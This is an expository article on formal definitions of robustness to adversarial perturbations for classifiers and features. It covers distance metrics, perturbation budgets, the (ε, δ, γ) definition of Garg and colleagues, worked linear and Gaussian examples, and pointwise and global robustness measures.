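# Formal definitions of robustness to adversarial perturbations for functions and datasets, and what their probabilities mean

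## Metrics, perturbations and adversarial examples

A function is robust to adversarial perturbations if small changes to its input, chosen by an adversary, rarely change its output much. The adversary picks the perturbation that alters the output most, from all those within a size limit under a stated measure of distance. An adversarial example is an input altered in this way that makes a machine learning model give a wrong answer. Most of the literature concerns image classifiers, which assign each image one label from a fixed list, but the same definitions apply to any input that can be written as a list of numbers.

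*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) gives two of the several formal definitions of robustness to adversarial perturbations. One bounds the probability of drawing an input that an adversary could perturb to change the output greatly. The other bounds how far the values computed for a whole dataset can shift. Both rely on some terms from geometry, probability and logic.

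### From the panda to a formal question

The best-known adversarial example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), is an altered photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a neural network for classifying photographs, classified the original as "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then raised or lowered the photograph's pixel values by .007, which on the network's internal scale is about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A person sees no difference between the two pictures, but GoogLeNet classified the altered one as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

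The pattern of ups and downs came from a calculation. Training a network means lowering its loss J, a number that is high when the answer is wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues computed, for each number in the image, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and moved every number in the harmful direction:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and ε the size of the step. They argued that tiny steps in many inputs are enough to fool a network because networks behave in a largely linear way. Take a classifier that adds up 3,072 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of size 0.01. If every input moves by 0.031 in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by about 0.96. If each direction is chosen by coin toss, most of the contributions cancel and the typical shift is about 0.017, about 55 times smaller.

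Since at least 2004, spammers had evaded simple filters by adding innocent words to their messages. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that deep networks with excellent test results fail in the same way, on changes that are hard to see, and coined the term "adversarial examples". Their finding contradicted the assumption, which had seemed safe, that a network which classifies an image correctly also classifies very similar images correctly. They posed a search problem: given an image x and a wrong label, find the shortest change r for which the network assigns that label to x + r, while all pixel values stay in their legal range. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they used an approximate one. It produced an adversarial example for every image they tried, including assorted pictures whose altered versions the network AlexNet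 all labelled "ostrich".

In one comparison on handwritten digits, tailored changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left accuracy at 51%, even though it made the digits hardly readable. Testing a model on images with random noise therefore reveals little about what an adversary can do to it.

These findings left open which measure of size makes a perturbation "small", and Szegedy and colleagues conceded that they did not know how often adversarial examples occur. These gaps soon mattered in practice, since a defence could look successful merely because the known attacks failed against it. Defensive distillation, a training method, had reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) then introduced three new attacks, each tailored to a different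 measure of distance, and all three succeeded against it every time. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) found no consensus on what robustness to adversarial attacks means, and *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) still calls the quantitative definition of robustness an open problem.

### Distances and balls

An input made of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, written ℝᵈ. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072. Researchers usually scale these values to between 0 and 1.

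A metric is a rule that assigns a distance dist(x, x') to every pair of points. The distance is zero only if the points coincide, it is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third point is never shorter. Many metrics come from a norm, which measures the length of a vector; the distance between x and x' is then the length of the difference v = x' − x. Three distances matter most here:

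- The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(v₁² + … + v_d²).
- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, max |vᵢ|.
- The Hamming distance is the number of coordinates that differ, however much they differ. Papers on adversarial examples often write it ℓ0, although it is not strictly a norm: doubling a change does not double the count.

The ε-ball around x is the set of all points x' with dist(x, x') ≤ ε. The adversary may replace x with any point in this ball, and ε is called the perturbation budget. Under ℓ∞ the ball is a cube, because each coordinate can change by up to ε independently of the others. Symbols vary between papers. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) uses γ for this radius, while Garg and colleagues use γ for a probability.

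The same change can be small under one distance and large under another. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares published robust models on benchmark tracks that allow CIFAR-10 images to change by up to 8/255 (about 0.031) in ℓ∞ or up to 0.5 in ℓ2. Three possible changes to such an image have the following sizes under the two distances.

| Change to a 3,072-number image | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Hamming |
|---|---|---|---|
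| Every number moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 3,072 |
| Every number moves by 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.50 | 3,072 |
| One number moves by 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

The change in the first row just fits the ℓ∞ budget, but its ℓ2 length is about three and a half times the ℓ2 budget. The change to a single number in the last row fits the ℓ2 budget but is about 16 times the ℓ∞ budget. Neither ball contains the other, so robustness under one of these budgets does not imply robustness under the other. Changing every coordinate by ε gives an ℓ2 length of ε√d, so the mismatch grows with the number of coordinates d. For an image of 150,528 numbers, a common size for larger photographs, a change of 4/255 in every number has an ℓ2 length of about 6.1.

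None of these distances matches human perception. Shifting a detailed photograph one pixel sideways barely changes what a person sees but can move it far under all three. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defends norm balls on the narrower ground that they make the adversary's power explicit, so others can reproduce a test.

### Distributions, datasets and quantifiers

A classifier is a function f that assigns one of k labels to each point of ℝᵈ. Its inputs come from a distribution D, which specifies how probable each region of the space is, and x ~ D means that x is a random draw from D. Nobody can write down D for photographs, so researchers use a dataset, a finite list of points X = (x₁, …, xₙ), such as the 11,000 images of digits that Garg and colleagues used in one experiment. Unlike a statement about X, a statement about D also covers inputs that nobody has collected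 yet. If X is a random sample from D, it can be used to estimate probabilities under D. For example, if the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 are independent draws from D, the share of them with some property estimates its probability under D with a standard error of at most half a percentage point.

The definitions of robustness differ mainly in where they place the phrases "there exists" and "for all". Consider a classifier of single numbers that returns 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards, with a perturbation budget of ε = 0.1. At x = 0.45, there exists a point within the budget with a different label, for instance 0.52. The adversary needs only one such point, so it succeeds even though three quarters of the interval from 0.35 to 0.55 has the label 0. At x = 0.7, all points within the budget have the label 1. The two conditions are negations of each other, since no point within the budget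 has a different label exactly when all of them have the same label as x.

One successful attack proves that the ball contains a harmful point, but however many attacks fail, a better one might still succeed. Showing that every point in the ball is harmless requires a mathematical proof, which Zhao calls a certificate.

It also matters whether the input or the change to it is chosen first. In the example, adding 0.08 changes the label of 0.45, and subtracting 0.08 changes the label of 0.55, but no single change alters both labels. An adversary who sees the input before choosing a change is therefore stronger than one who must choose in advance. The first definition of Garg and colleagues assumes the stronger adversary, because x is drawn first and "there exists x'" is inside the probability.

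### The metric and the budget as part of the claim

Recent texts make these choices part of the definition. Zhao defines an adversarial example for an input x with label y as a point within distance ε of x whose predicted label is not y, and adds that "the norm and the radius are part of the robustness specification." In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define robust accuracy as the fraction of test images for which no perturbation of ℓ∞ norm at most 8/255 leads to a wrong label. By that standard, a conventionally trained network with 94.78% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images has a robust accuracy of 0%.

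A ball in 3,072 dimensions is too large to search completely, so Salvatore and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and counted an image as robust if all four failed. They point out that the result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might succeed where these four failed.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model on Bunzel's ℓ∞ track scores 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.28% under attack. The second figure means that for 75.28% of the CIFAR-10 test images, AutoAttack found no change of at most 8/255 per coordinate that made the model wrong. Calling the model "75% robust" leaves out the test set, the attack, the distance and the budget. A different budget ε would give a different percentage, so *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends reporting a curve of robust accuracy against ε instead of a single point. The choice of distance can change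 how a robustness measure behaves as well as its value, according to *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026).

### Why study features apart from labels

Robust accuracy requires a model to be right and to stay right under attack. These requirements can conflict. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything is perfectly robust in the sense that its output never changes, but on ten equally common classes it is right only 10% of the time. The conflict is milder in real models. On Bunzel's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track, robust models score on average 7.6 percentage points lower on unaltered images than ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture.

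Zhao gives a simple model of how this can happen. Let the label be +1 or −1. One measurement nearly always equals the label, and many others are very noisy, with an average of 0.1 times the label. With 10,000 noisy measurements of unit variance, their mean lies ten standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so a classifier that averages them is almost perfectly accurate. An adversary who may move each measurement by 0.2 can push that mean just as far to the wrong side, but can only lower the strong measurement from 1 to 0.8 when the label is +1. A robust classifier therefore has to rely on the strong measurement and give up whatever accuracy the others would have added.

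Garg and colleagues responded by leaving labels out of the definition. They study features, functions that assign a real number to each input, and require only that the number be stable under perturbation and vary across the data. The second condition excludes constant functions. They had three reasons for leaving out labels. First, it separates the difficulty of being robust from the difficulty of being accurate. Second, they hoped to build classifiers from robust features. If a perturbation changes a feature by at most 0.031, and a classifier's score changes by at most 3 for each unit of the feature, the score changes by at most 0.093. Third, if the geometry of a dataset prevents every sufficiently varied function from being robust, it also prevents every sufficiently varied classifier from being robust.

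However, a robust feature need not be informative. Average brightness is robust because it varies a good deal from one photograph to the next, while an adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can change it by at most 0.031. But it is of little help in telling a cat from a dog. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their features are not guaranteed in advance to carry information about labels, and they treat this as an empirical question.

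## Robustness of a function over a distribution

The first definition of Garg and colleagues, Definition 1 in their paper, applies to a function f that assigns a real number to each point of ℝᵈ. Given a distribution D over ℝᵈ and a metric dist, f is (ε, δ, γ) robust to adversarial perturbations if

Pr_{x ~ D}[there exists x' such that dist(x, x') ≤ ε and |f(x) − f(x')| ≥ δ] ≤ γ

We call an input x vulnerable if some x' within the budget ε changes the output by at least δ. A function is (ε, δ, γ) robust if a random draw from D is vulnerable with probability at most γ.

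### Three numbers and the order of events

The budget ε is a distance between inputs. The output tolerance δ is a difference between outputs, so its meaning depends on the scale of f. A change of 1 is the largest possible for a function with outputs 0 and 1, but trivial for one whose outputs range over thousands. γ is an upper bound on the probability that an input drawn from D is vulnerable, so a function that is (0.1, 1, 0.05) robust is also (0.1, 1, 0.2) robust. The smallest γ that works is the exact probability, which the examples below compute.

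The adversary picks x' after seeing x, so the only randomness is in the draw of x. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* includes an attack model with the same order of events, in which the adversary chooses the perturbation after seeing both the fitted function and the test point.

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) reverses the order, with the adversary looking for one fixed vector v that changes the label of most images when added to them. Any input that v fools is vulnerable, so the success rate of the best fixed v can't exceed the share of vulnerable inputs, but it can be much lower. For the earlier classifier that switches from 0 to 1 at 0.5, with x uniform between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the 20% of inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 are vulnerable. A fixed shift of +0.1 fools only those between 0.4 and 0.5, a shift of −0.1 fools only those between 0.5 and 0.6, and no fixed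 shift of size at most ε fools more than 10% of inputs.

The share of vulnerable inputs never falls as ε grows, because the adversary has more points to choose from, and never rises as δ grows, because the output must change by more. The function f(x) = x², again with x uniform between 0 and 1, shows both effects. The adversary changes the output most by increasing x by the full ε, which adds 2εx + ε² to the output. This change grows with x, so x is vulnerable exactly when x ≥ (δ − ε²)/(2ε).

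| Budget ε | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.11 | δ = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 97.5% | 82.5% | 62.5% |

All nine entries describe the same function and distribution. The largest change is never negative, so by Markov's inequality, the probability that it reaches δ is at most its average divided by δ. This bound holds for every δ but is rough. At ε = 0.1, the average is 0.11, so the bound at δ = 0.19 is 58%, well above the true probability of 10%.

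### What the definition implies for accuracy

Garg and colleagues state, without giving the short proof, that if a binary classifier f is (ε, 1, γ) robust, then adversarial perturbations of size ε can lower its accuracy by at most γ.

Suppose f outputs 0 or 1, and let y be the correct label of x. Ordinary accuracy is the probability that f(x) = y. Accuracy under attack is the probability that f(x') = y for every x' within distance ε of x, where y is still the label of x. These points include x itself, so any input that f classifies correctly under attack is also classified correctly without one. The loss of accuracy is therefore the probability of drawing an input for which f(x) = y but f(x') ≠ y for some x' within ε of x. For such an input, f(x) and f(x') differ by 1, so the input is vulnerable at δ = 1. The probability of drawing a vulnerable input is at most γ, so the loss of accuracy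 is also at most γ.

The argument also gives the exact loss of accuracy under attack, which is the probability that x is vulnerable and f classifies it correctly. Vulnerable inputs that f already misclassifies do not add to this loss. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang et al., 2019) accordingly decomposes the error under attack into the ordinary error plus a "boundary error", the probability that an input is correctly classified but lies within ε of the classifier's decision boundary.

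Their toy example reaches the worst case. They spread x uniformly over the interval from 0 to 1, cut the interval into pieces of length ε, and alternate the correct label from piece to piece. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has 100% accuracy, but practically every input lies within ε of a piece with the other label, so 100% of inputs are vulnerable and accuracy under attack is 0%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has 50% accuracy with or without an attack. A classifier that gives the wrong label on every piece is just as vulnerable as the perfect one, but its accuracy is 0% with or without an attack.

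So γ alone bounds the loss from above but not from below. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, recover a bound from below by bringing in the ordinary error. They call the share of vulnerable inputs of a two-label classifier its boundary susceptibility probability, written B here. Let E₀ be the classifier's ordinary excess error, the amount by which its error exceeds the lowest that any classifier could reach without an attack. Let E_ε be its error under attack minus that same minimum. For every classifier and every distribution they prove that

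½(E₀ + B) ≤ E_ε ≤ E₀ + B

If a classifier f is 2 percentage points less accurate than the best possible classifier and 8% of inputs are vulnerable, its excess error under attack is between 5 and 10 points. The upper bound follows from the accuracy claim. The lower bound holds because the best classifier picks the likelier label at each input. Where f agrees with it, f is right at least half the time, so correct answers that an attack can overturn make up at least half of the vulnerable probability there. Where f disagrees, it is right less often, but the shortfall from half is at most E₀/2, where E₀ is the excess error f already has without an attack.

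Many papers label the two classes −1 and 1, so a changed label moves the output by 2. Every δ above 0 and up to 2 then picks out the same vulnerable inputs, so the accuracy bound still holds at δ = 1. With outputs 0 and 1, the corresponding range ends at 1. At δ = 1.5, a classifier with outputs 0 and 1 passes automatically because its output can never change by that much, while the same classifier with outputs −1 and 1 can still fail. For ten classes numbered 0 to 9, δ = 1 still registers every change of label. A larger δ, such as 2, would ignore a change from 3 to 4 but count one from 3 to 8, even though the numbers only name the classes.

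### Linear functions

Let f(x) = w·x, the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by a fixed weight. If the adversary adds v to x, the output changes by w·v, which does not depend on x. The largest change the adversary can cause is therefore the same at every input.

The largest change that a perturbation of size at most ε can make to w·x is ε‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of w. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) gives the standard definition of ‖w‖\* as the largest value of |w·v| over all v of norm at most 1. Under ℓ2, the best direction is along w, and the dual norm is the ordinary length ‖w‖₂. Under ℓ∞, the adversary moves every coordinate by the full ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Coordinate i then contributes ε|wᵢ|, so the dual norm is ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights. For the general case, *A Robust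 Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) uses Hölder's inequality to show that no perturbation within the budget can exceed ε‖w‖\*, then gives a perturbation that reaches that value.

Every input is vulnerable if ε‖w‖\* ≥ δ, and none is otherwise, so the exact share of vulnerable inputs is either 1 or 0, whatever the distribution. In the earlier example of 3,072 weights of 0.01, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a change of at most about 0.96, so every input is vulnerable at δ = 0.9 and none is at δ = 1. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of at most about 0.28, so no input is vulnerable at δ = 0.9. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that n weights of average size m allow an ℓ∞ adversary a change of εmn, which grows in proportion to n.

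The same constant appears in linear regression. In *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026) write the worst-case squared error at a data point as (|w·x − y| + ε‖w‖\*)². An optimal attack adds the same amount, ε‖w‖\*, to the absolute error at every point, so for a given budget ε, only choosing weights with a smaller dual norm reduces it.

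### Linear classifiers under a Gaussian distribution

The distribution matters once a threshold turns the linear function into a classifier. Let f(x) = sign(w·x), with outputs −1 and 1, and let w have Euclidean length 1. The adversary must push w·x across zero to change the label, and it can shift w·x by at most ε‖w‖\*. Apart from ties, an input is therefore vulnerable exactly when |w·x| ≤ ε‖w‖\*.

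Suppose that D is the standard Gaussian distribution, under which each coordinate of x is an independent normal number with mean 0 and variance 1. Because w has length 1, w·x is then also a standard normal number, in any dimension. Writing Φ for the probability that such a number falls below a given value, the share of vulnerable inputs is

Pr[|w·x| ≤ ε‖w‖\*] = 2Φ(ε‖w‖\*) − 1

Under ℓ2, the dual norm of w is 1. A budget of ε = 0.1 makes about 8% of inputs vulnerable, and ε = 0.5 makes about 38% vulnerable. If the correct label is always sign(w·x), accuracy falls from 100% to about 92% at the smaller budget and 62% at the larger one. For small budgets, the share of vulnerable inputs is about 0.8ε.

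These budgets are small compared with the inputs. A standard Gaussian point in 10,000 dimensions has a length of about 100, but half of all inputs lie within 0.67 of the decision boundary. An adversary can therefore change the labels of half the inputs by altering each by less than 1% of its length. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the size of the perturbation that a linear classifier's label can withstand as |w·x|/‖w‖, which need not grow with the length of x.

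Under ℓ∞ the answer also depends on how the weights are spread. If all are equal, w = (1, …, 1)/√d and ‖w‖₁ = √d. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the adversary can shift each coordinate by 0.01, which changes w·x by 0.0001 per coordinate and by 1 in total. The adversary can then push about 68% of inputs across the boundary, compared with 0.8% under an ℓ2 budget of the same size.

| Dimension d | ε = 0.01 in ℓ2 | ε = 0.01 in ℓ∞ |
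|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 8.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 68% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.8% | nearly 100% |

High dimension alone does not cause the increase. If w = (1, 0, …, 0), the classifier depends only on the first coordinate. Then ‖w‖₁ = 1, and the share is 0.8% under both distances in every dimension.

Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, call the same share the boundary volume. They note that for linear classifiers and ℓ2 perturbations, it is at most proportional to the budget under a family of well-behaved, bell-shaped distributions that includes the Gaussian. This fails badly for another classifier they give, the sign of a product of k coordinates, because an adversary can flip the sign by moving whichever coordinate is closest to zero past it. With k = 100 and ε = 0.01, each coordinate is within ε of zero with probability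 0.8%, and at least one of the hundred is with probability 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. This matters for learning linear classifiers from noisy labels because the standard efficient method returns the sign of a polynomial, which can be accurate and still have a large boundary volume.

### Ties at the threshold

Definition 1 counts a change of exactly δ as a failure, but the dataset definition in the same paper allows a shift of exactly δ. For the linear function f(x) = w·x, the choice of convention matters only when δ = ε‖w‖\*. Every input is then vulnerable under "at least δ", while none would be under "more than δ".

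The convention causes real trouble at δ = 0. Every change is at least 0, and x' = x is always within the budget, so every input of every function is vulnerable, even if the function is constant. As printed, Definition 1 allows (ε, 0, γ) robustness only with γ = 1. Yet Garg and colleagues later claim (ε, 0, γ) robustness with a very small γ for a feature map on two concentric spheres. Their proof makes the intended meaning clear. Outside a γ fraction of the inputs, no perturbation within the budget changes the output at all. (The output there is a vector, so a norm has to replace the absolute value as well.)

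Writing "more than δ" in the definition would fix this claim but break the earlier one about accuracy. A classifier with outputs 0 and 1 cannot change its output by more than 1, so every such classifier would be (ε, 1, 0) robust, however fragile. A simpler solution is to keep the definition as printed and read (ε, 0, γ) robustness as (ε, δ, γ) robustness for every δ above 0. As δ shrinks towards 0, the set of vulnerable inputs grows to include every input whose output can change at all, so under this reading the probability of drawing such an input is at most γ.

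Ties can also occur when a distance is exactly ε. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) compare three conventions: the adversary may move a point by at most ε, by strictly less than ε, or to any limit of permitted positions. For a binary classifier in ℝᵈ, with distances given by a norm, these conventions disagree only on a set of volume zero. If D has a density, as the Gaussian does, this set has probability zero, so the choice of convention does not matter. The same goes for the value of sign(0) in the Gaussian example, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues set to +1. If D puts positive probability on single points, as a finite dataset does, how ties are resolved can change the answer.

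### Inputs that the distribution never produces

The input x comes from D, but x' can be any point of ℝᵈ within the budget. In the example of f(x) = x² with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.19, the inputs between 0.9 and 1 are vulnerable, and the adversary succeeds by moving them to values between 1 and 1.1, which D never produces. If x' also has to lie between 0 and 1, the share of vulnerable inputs drops from 10% to zero.

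Zhang, Peng and Yang impose this kind of restriction by keeping all perturbed points inside the cube [0, 1]ᵈ. The restriction is natural for images, since image files cannot store negative brightness. It also changes the linear case, because a pixel that is already black cannot get darker. The largest change in w·x then depends on x, and the share of vulnerable inputs can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A much stronger restriction, to points that D could produce, would exclude most adversarial images, because no camera would have taken them. Those images matter because a classifier still has to label them.

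γ therefore depends on values of f at points that never appear in ordinary test data. Suppose D produces 0 and 1 with equal probability, and ε = 0.1. A classifier that switches from 0 to 1 at 0.5 has no vulnerable inputs. One that switches at 0.05 gives the same answers on all data from D, but half of its inputs are vulnerable. γ depends only on values of f within ε of the data. Similarly, Kim and Kwon (2026) point out in an example in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* that a classifier may take any values on points farther than ε from the data without affecting its risk under attack.

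### A different distribution

The share of vulnerable inputs depends on both f and D, except in special cases such as unrestricted linear functions. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the classifier sign(w·x) has 38% vulnerable inputs under the standard Gaussian, which is densest at the decision boundary. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) uses a distribution made of two Gaussian clouds, one for each label, with centres on opposite sides of the origin. If the clouds are equally likely and have unit variance, and their centres are at a distance of 2 from the decision boundary, only 6.1% of inputs are vulnerable for the same classifier and budget.

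The accuracy bound is also loose in this example. An attack lowers accuracy from 97.7% to 93.3%, a loss of 4.4 percentage points. The remaining 1.7 points of the vulnerable share are inputs that were already on the wrong side of the boundary.

How well γ holds for a new distribution D' depends on how D' differs from D. If they differ in only 1% of their probability mass, the share of vulnerable inputs differs by at most one percentage point, because the set of vulnerable inputs depends only on f, ε and δ. But if all inputs lie just beyond the adversary's reach, shifting them slightly towards the decision boundary can raise the share from 0 to 1.

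Kim and Kwon show that such jumps can occur even for the best possible classifier. They place three equally likely classes at the points (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and let the adversary move each point by up to 1, measured as the sum of the absolute coordinate changes. All three can reach the origin, where the classifier can only guess, so its lowest possible error under attack is 2/3. If the third point starts even slightly further left, it can no longer reach any position that another class can reach. The classifier can then always identify the third class and has to guess only between the other two, so the lowest possible error drops to 1/3.

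For binary classifiers, the share of points vulnerable at a larger budget limits the share vulnerable at a smaller budget after the points move slightly. Suppose we obtain D' from D by moving each point by at most η. If a moved point is vulnerable at budget ε, the original point is vulnerable at budget ε + η, because either the move alone crosses the decision boundary or the move and the attack together do. The vulnerable share under D' at budget ε is therefore at most the vulnerable share under D at budget ε + η.

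### Whether the probability exists

Definition 1 assumes that the vulnerable inputs form a set with a well-defined probability. The usual theory assigns probabilities to the Borel sets, which can be built from balls by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Because "there exists x'" ranges over uncountably many points, the set of vulnerable inputs may not be Borel. Pydi and Jog prove that for every ε above 0 there is a Borel set for which the set of all points within ε of it is not Borel. If a classifier outputs 1 on such a set and 0 elsewhere, the usual theory may assign no probability to its vulnerable inputs. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) notes that the worst-case loss over a ball has the same problem. Kim and Kwon cite the usual formulation's lack of rigour before turning to one based on perturbed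 distributions.

A standard extension of the theory, from Borel sets to universally measurable sets, removes the difficulty. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) gives a short argument for the zone around a set, and the argument adapts directly to Definition 1. If dist is one of the usual metrics and f is Borel measurable, which means that the inputs with f(x) ≤ t form a Borel set for every t, then the pairs (x, x') with dist(x, x') ≤ ε and |f(x) − f(x')| ≥ δ also form a Borel set. The vulnerable inputs are the first members of these pairs, so they form the projection of that set onto x. This projection may not be Borel, but it is always universally measurable. For any distribution D, it lies between two Borel sets of equal probability, so its probability under D can only be the value they share. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate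 Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) uses the same extension for its integrals.

With this reading, the probability in Definition 1 exists for every Borel measurable f and every D. The extension is unnecessary for neural networks with continuous activation functions when distances come from a norm. The output of such a network is continuous in x, and so is the largest change that an adversary can cause at x. The vulnerable inputs therefore form a closed set, which is Borel.

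## Robustness at one input, at most inputs and at all inputs

Definition 1 measures how many inputs an adversary could exploit with a fixed budget. One can also fix an input and find the smallest budget the adversary would need there. Knowing this smallest budget for every input is enough to calculate the share of vulnerable inputs at any budget.

### The distance to the nearest change of label

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, call a classifier f robust at an input x, for a budget ε, if every x' within distance ε of x has the same label as x. The pointwise robustness of f at x, written ρ(x), is the budget at which this stops being true:

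ρ(x) = inf{ε ≥ 0 : there exists x' such that dist(x, x') ≤ ε and f(x') ≠ f(x)}

They measured distance in ℓ∞, but any metric will do. The infimum, inf, is the largest number that does not exceed any member of the set. It replaces a minimum because the set may have no smallest member. For example, the earlier classifier returns 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards. At x = 0.45, the smallest move that changes the label is 0.05. At x = 0.55, the adversary has to move the input by more than 0.05, because 0.5 itself still has the label 1. Both inputs have ρ(x) = 0.05. For the linear classifier sign(w·x), ρ(x) is |w·x|/‖w‖\*, and for a constant classifier it is infinite.

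Finding ρ(x) exactly is usually intractable for a neural network. Networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, are linear on each of many small regions, so Bastani and colleagues searched only the region that contains x. They looked for the nearest point there where the class with the second-highest score overtakes the top class. This search is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. Because it covers only part of the space, the distance it finds is at least ρ(x) and may be larger.

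Two statistics summarise ρ over a distribution D. The adversarial frequency is the probability that ρ(x) is at most ε, and the adversarial severity is the average of ρ(x) over the inputs that meet this condition:

φ(ε) = Pr[ρ(x) ≤ ε]  and  μ(ε) = E[ρ(x) | ρ(x) ≤ ε]

If every change of label counts as a failure, the adversarial frequency equals the exact share of vulnerable inputs in Definition 1, written γ(ε) from here on, except possibly when some inputs have ρ(x) exactly equal to ε. Inputs with ρ(x) below ε are always vulnerable, and inputs with ρ(x) above ε never are. Inputs with ρ(x) equal to ε have positive probability for at most countably many values of ε.

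A smaller severity is worse because smaller perturbations are enough to change the label. For the threshold classifier with x uniform between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the frequency is 20% and the severity is 0.05. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency more important and use severity to separate networks with similar frequencies. Severity can mislead when the frequencies differ. Suppose 10% of inputs have ρ(x) = 0.01, another 10% have ρ(x) = 0.09, and the rest have ρ(x) above 0.1. The frequency is 20% and the severity is 0.05. If better training raises ρ(x) above 0.1 for the second group, the frequency falls to 10%, but the severity drops to 0.01, which looks five times worse although no input has become easier to attack.

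### The mean distance and the whole curve

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, average ρ(x), measured in ℓ2, over all inputs instead of fixing a budget. The resulting mean minimal perturbation depends on the classifier and the input distribution but not on the correct labels.

They illustrate it with square images of d pixels that show a single line. They add a small number a to every pixel if the line is vertical and subtract a if it is horizontal. A linear classifier can tell the two kinds of image apart perfectly by total brightness, without using the direction of the line, but every image then lies at distance a√d from the decision boundary. For images of 2 × 2 pixels with a = 0.05, that distance is 0.1, while an image with a vertical line has a length of about 1.5. The share of vulnerable images therefore jumps from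 0 to 100% once the budget reaches 0.1. A quadratic classifier that uses the direction of the line also classifies every image correctly, and the adversary has to alter the line visibly to change its output.

The mean minimal perturbation is the area under the curve of 1 − γ(ε):

E[ρ(x)] = ∫₀^∞ (1 − γ(ε)) dε

An input with ρ(x) = 0.3 is robust at every ε below 0.3 and at none above it, so it contributes to the curve's height only between ε = 0 and ε = 0.3. The area under the curve is therefore the average of ρ(x) over all inputs. For the threshold classifier, 1 − γ(ε) falls in a straight line from 1 at ε = 0 to 0 at ε = 0.5. The triangle under this line has area 0.25, which equals the average of |x − 0.5|.

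Two curves with the same area under them can have very different heights at any one point. Suppose each input has two coordinates. The first is 1 or −1. The second has size 0.1 in 90% of cases and 9.1 in the other 10%, and its sign is random. Classifier A returns the sign of the first coordinate, and classifier B returns the sign of the second. The mean distance to the boundary is 1 for A and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 9.1 = 1 for B.

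| Budget ε | Vulnerable inputs, A | Vulnerable inputs, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 90% |
| 2 | 100% | 90% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

At ε = 0.5, A is perfectly robust and B fails on 90% of inputs. At ε = 2, B is slightly better. Even if we knew that no input lies farther than 9.1 from the boundary, a mean distance of 1 would let us conclude only that γ(0.5) is at most 94%.

A single value of γ(ε) has the opposite weakness, since it ignores every other budget. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) therefore proposes describing a model by its whole curve, and notes that its shape can depend on the norm. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) uses such curves to show that comparing classifiers at one threshold misses properties that matter for ranking them. When two curves cross, as those of A and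 B do, which classifier looks more robust depends on the budget.

### Why a useful classifier cannot be robust everywhere

The strictest summary of ρ is its smallest value. A classifier is globally robust for a budget ε if any two points of its domain within distance ε of each other have the same label. The condition mentions no distribution and allows no exceptions. (A classifier can also be called locally robust, which means robust at one given input.)

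On a connected domain, only constant classifiers meet this condition. If a classifier gives two points a and b different labels, we can draw a path from a to b inside the domain and mark points along it, each within ε of the one before. The label must change between at least two consecutive points, and the classifier is not robust at either of them because they are within ε of each other.

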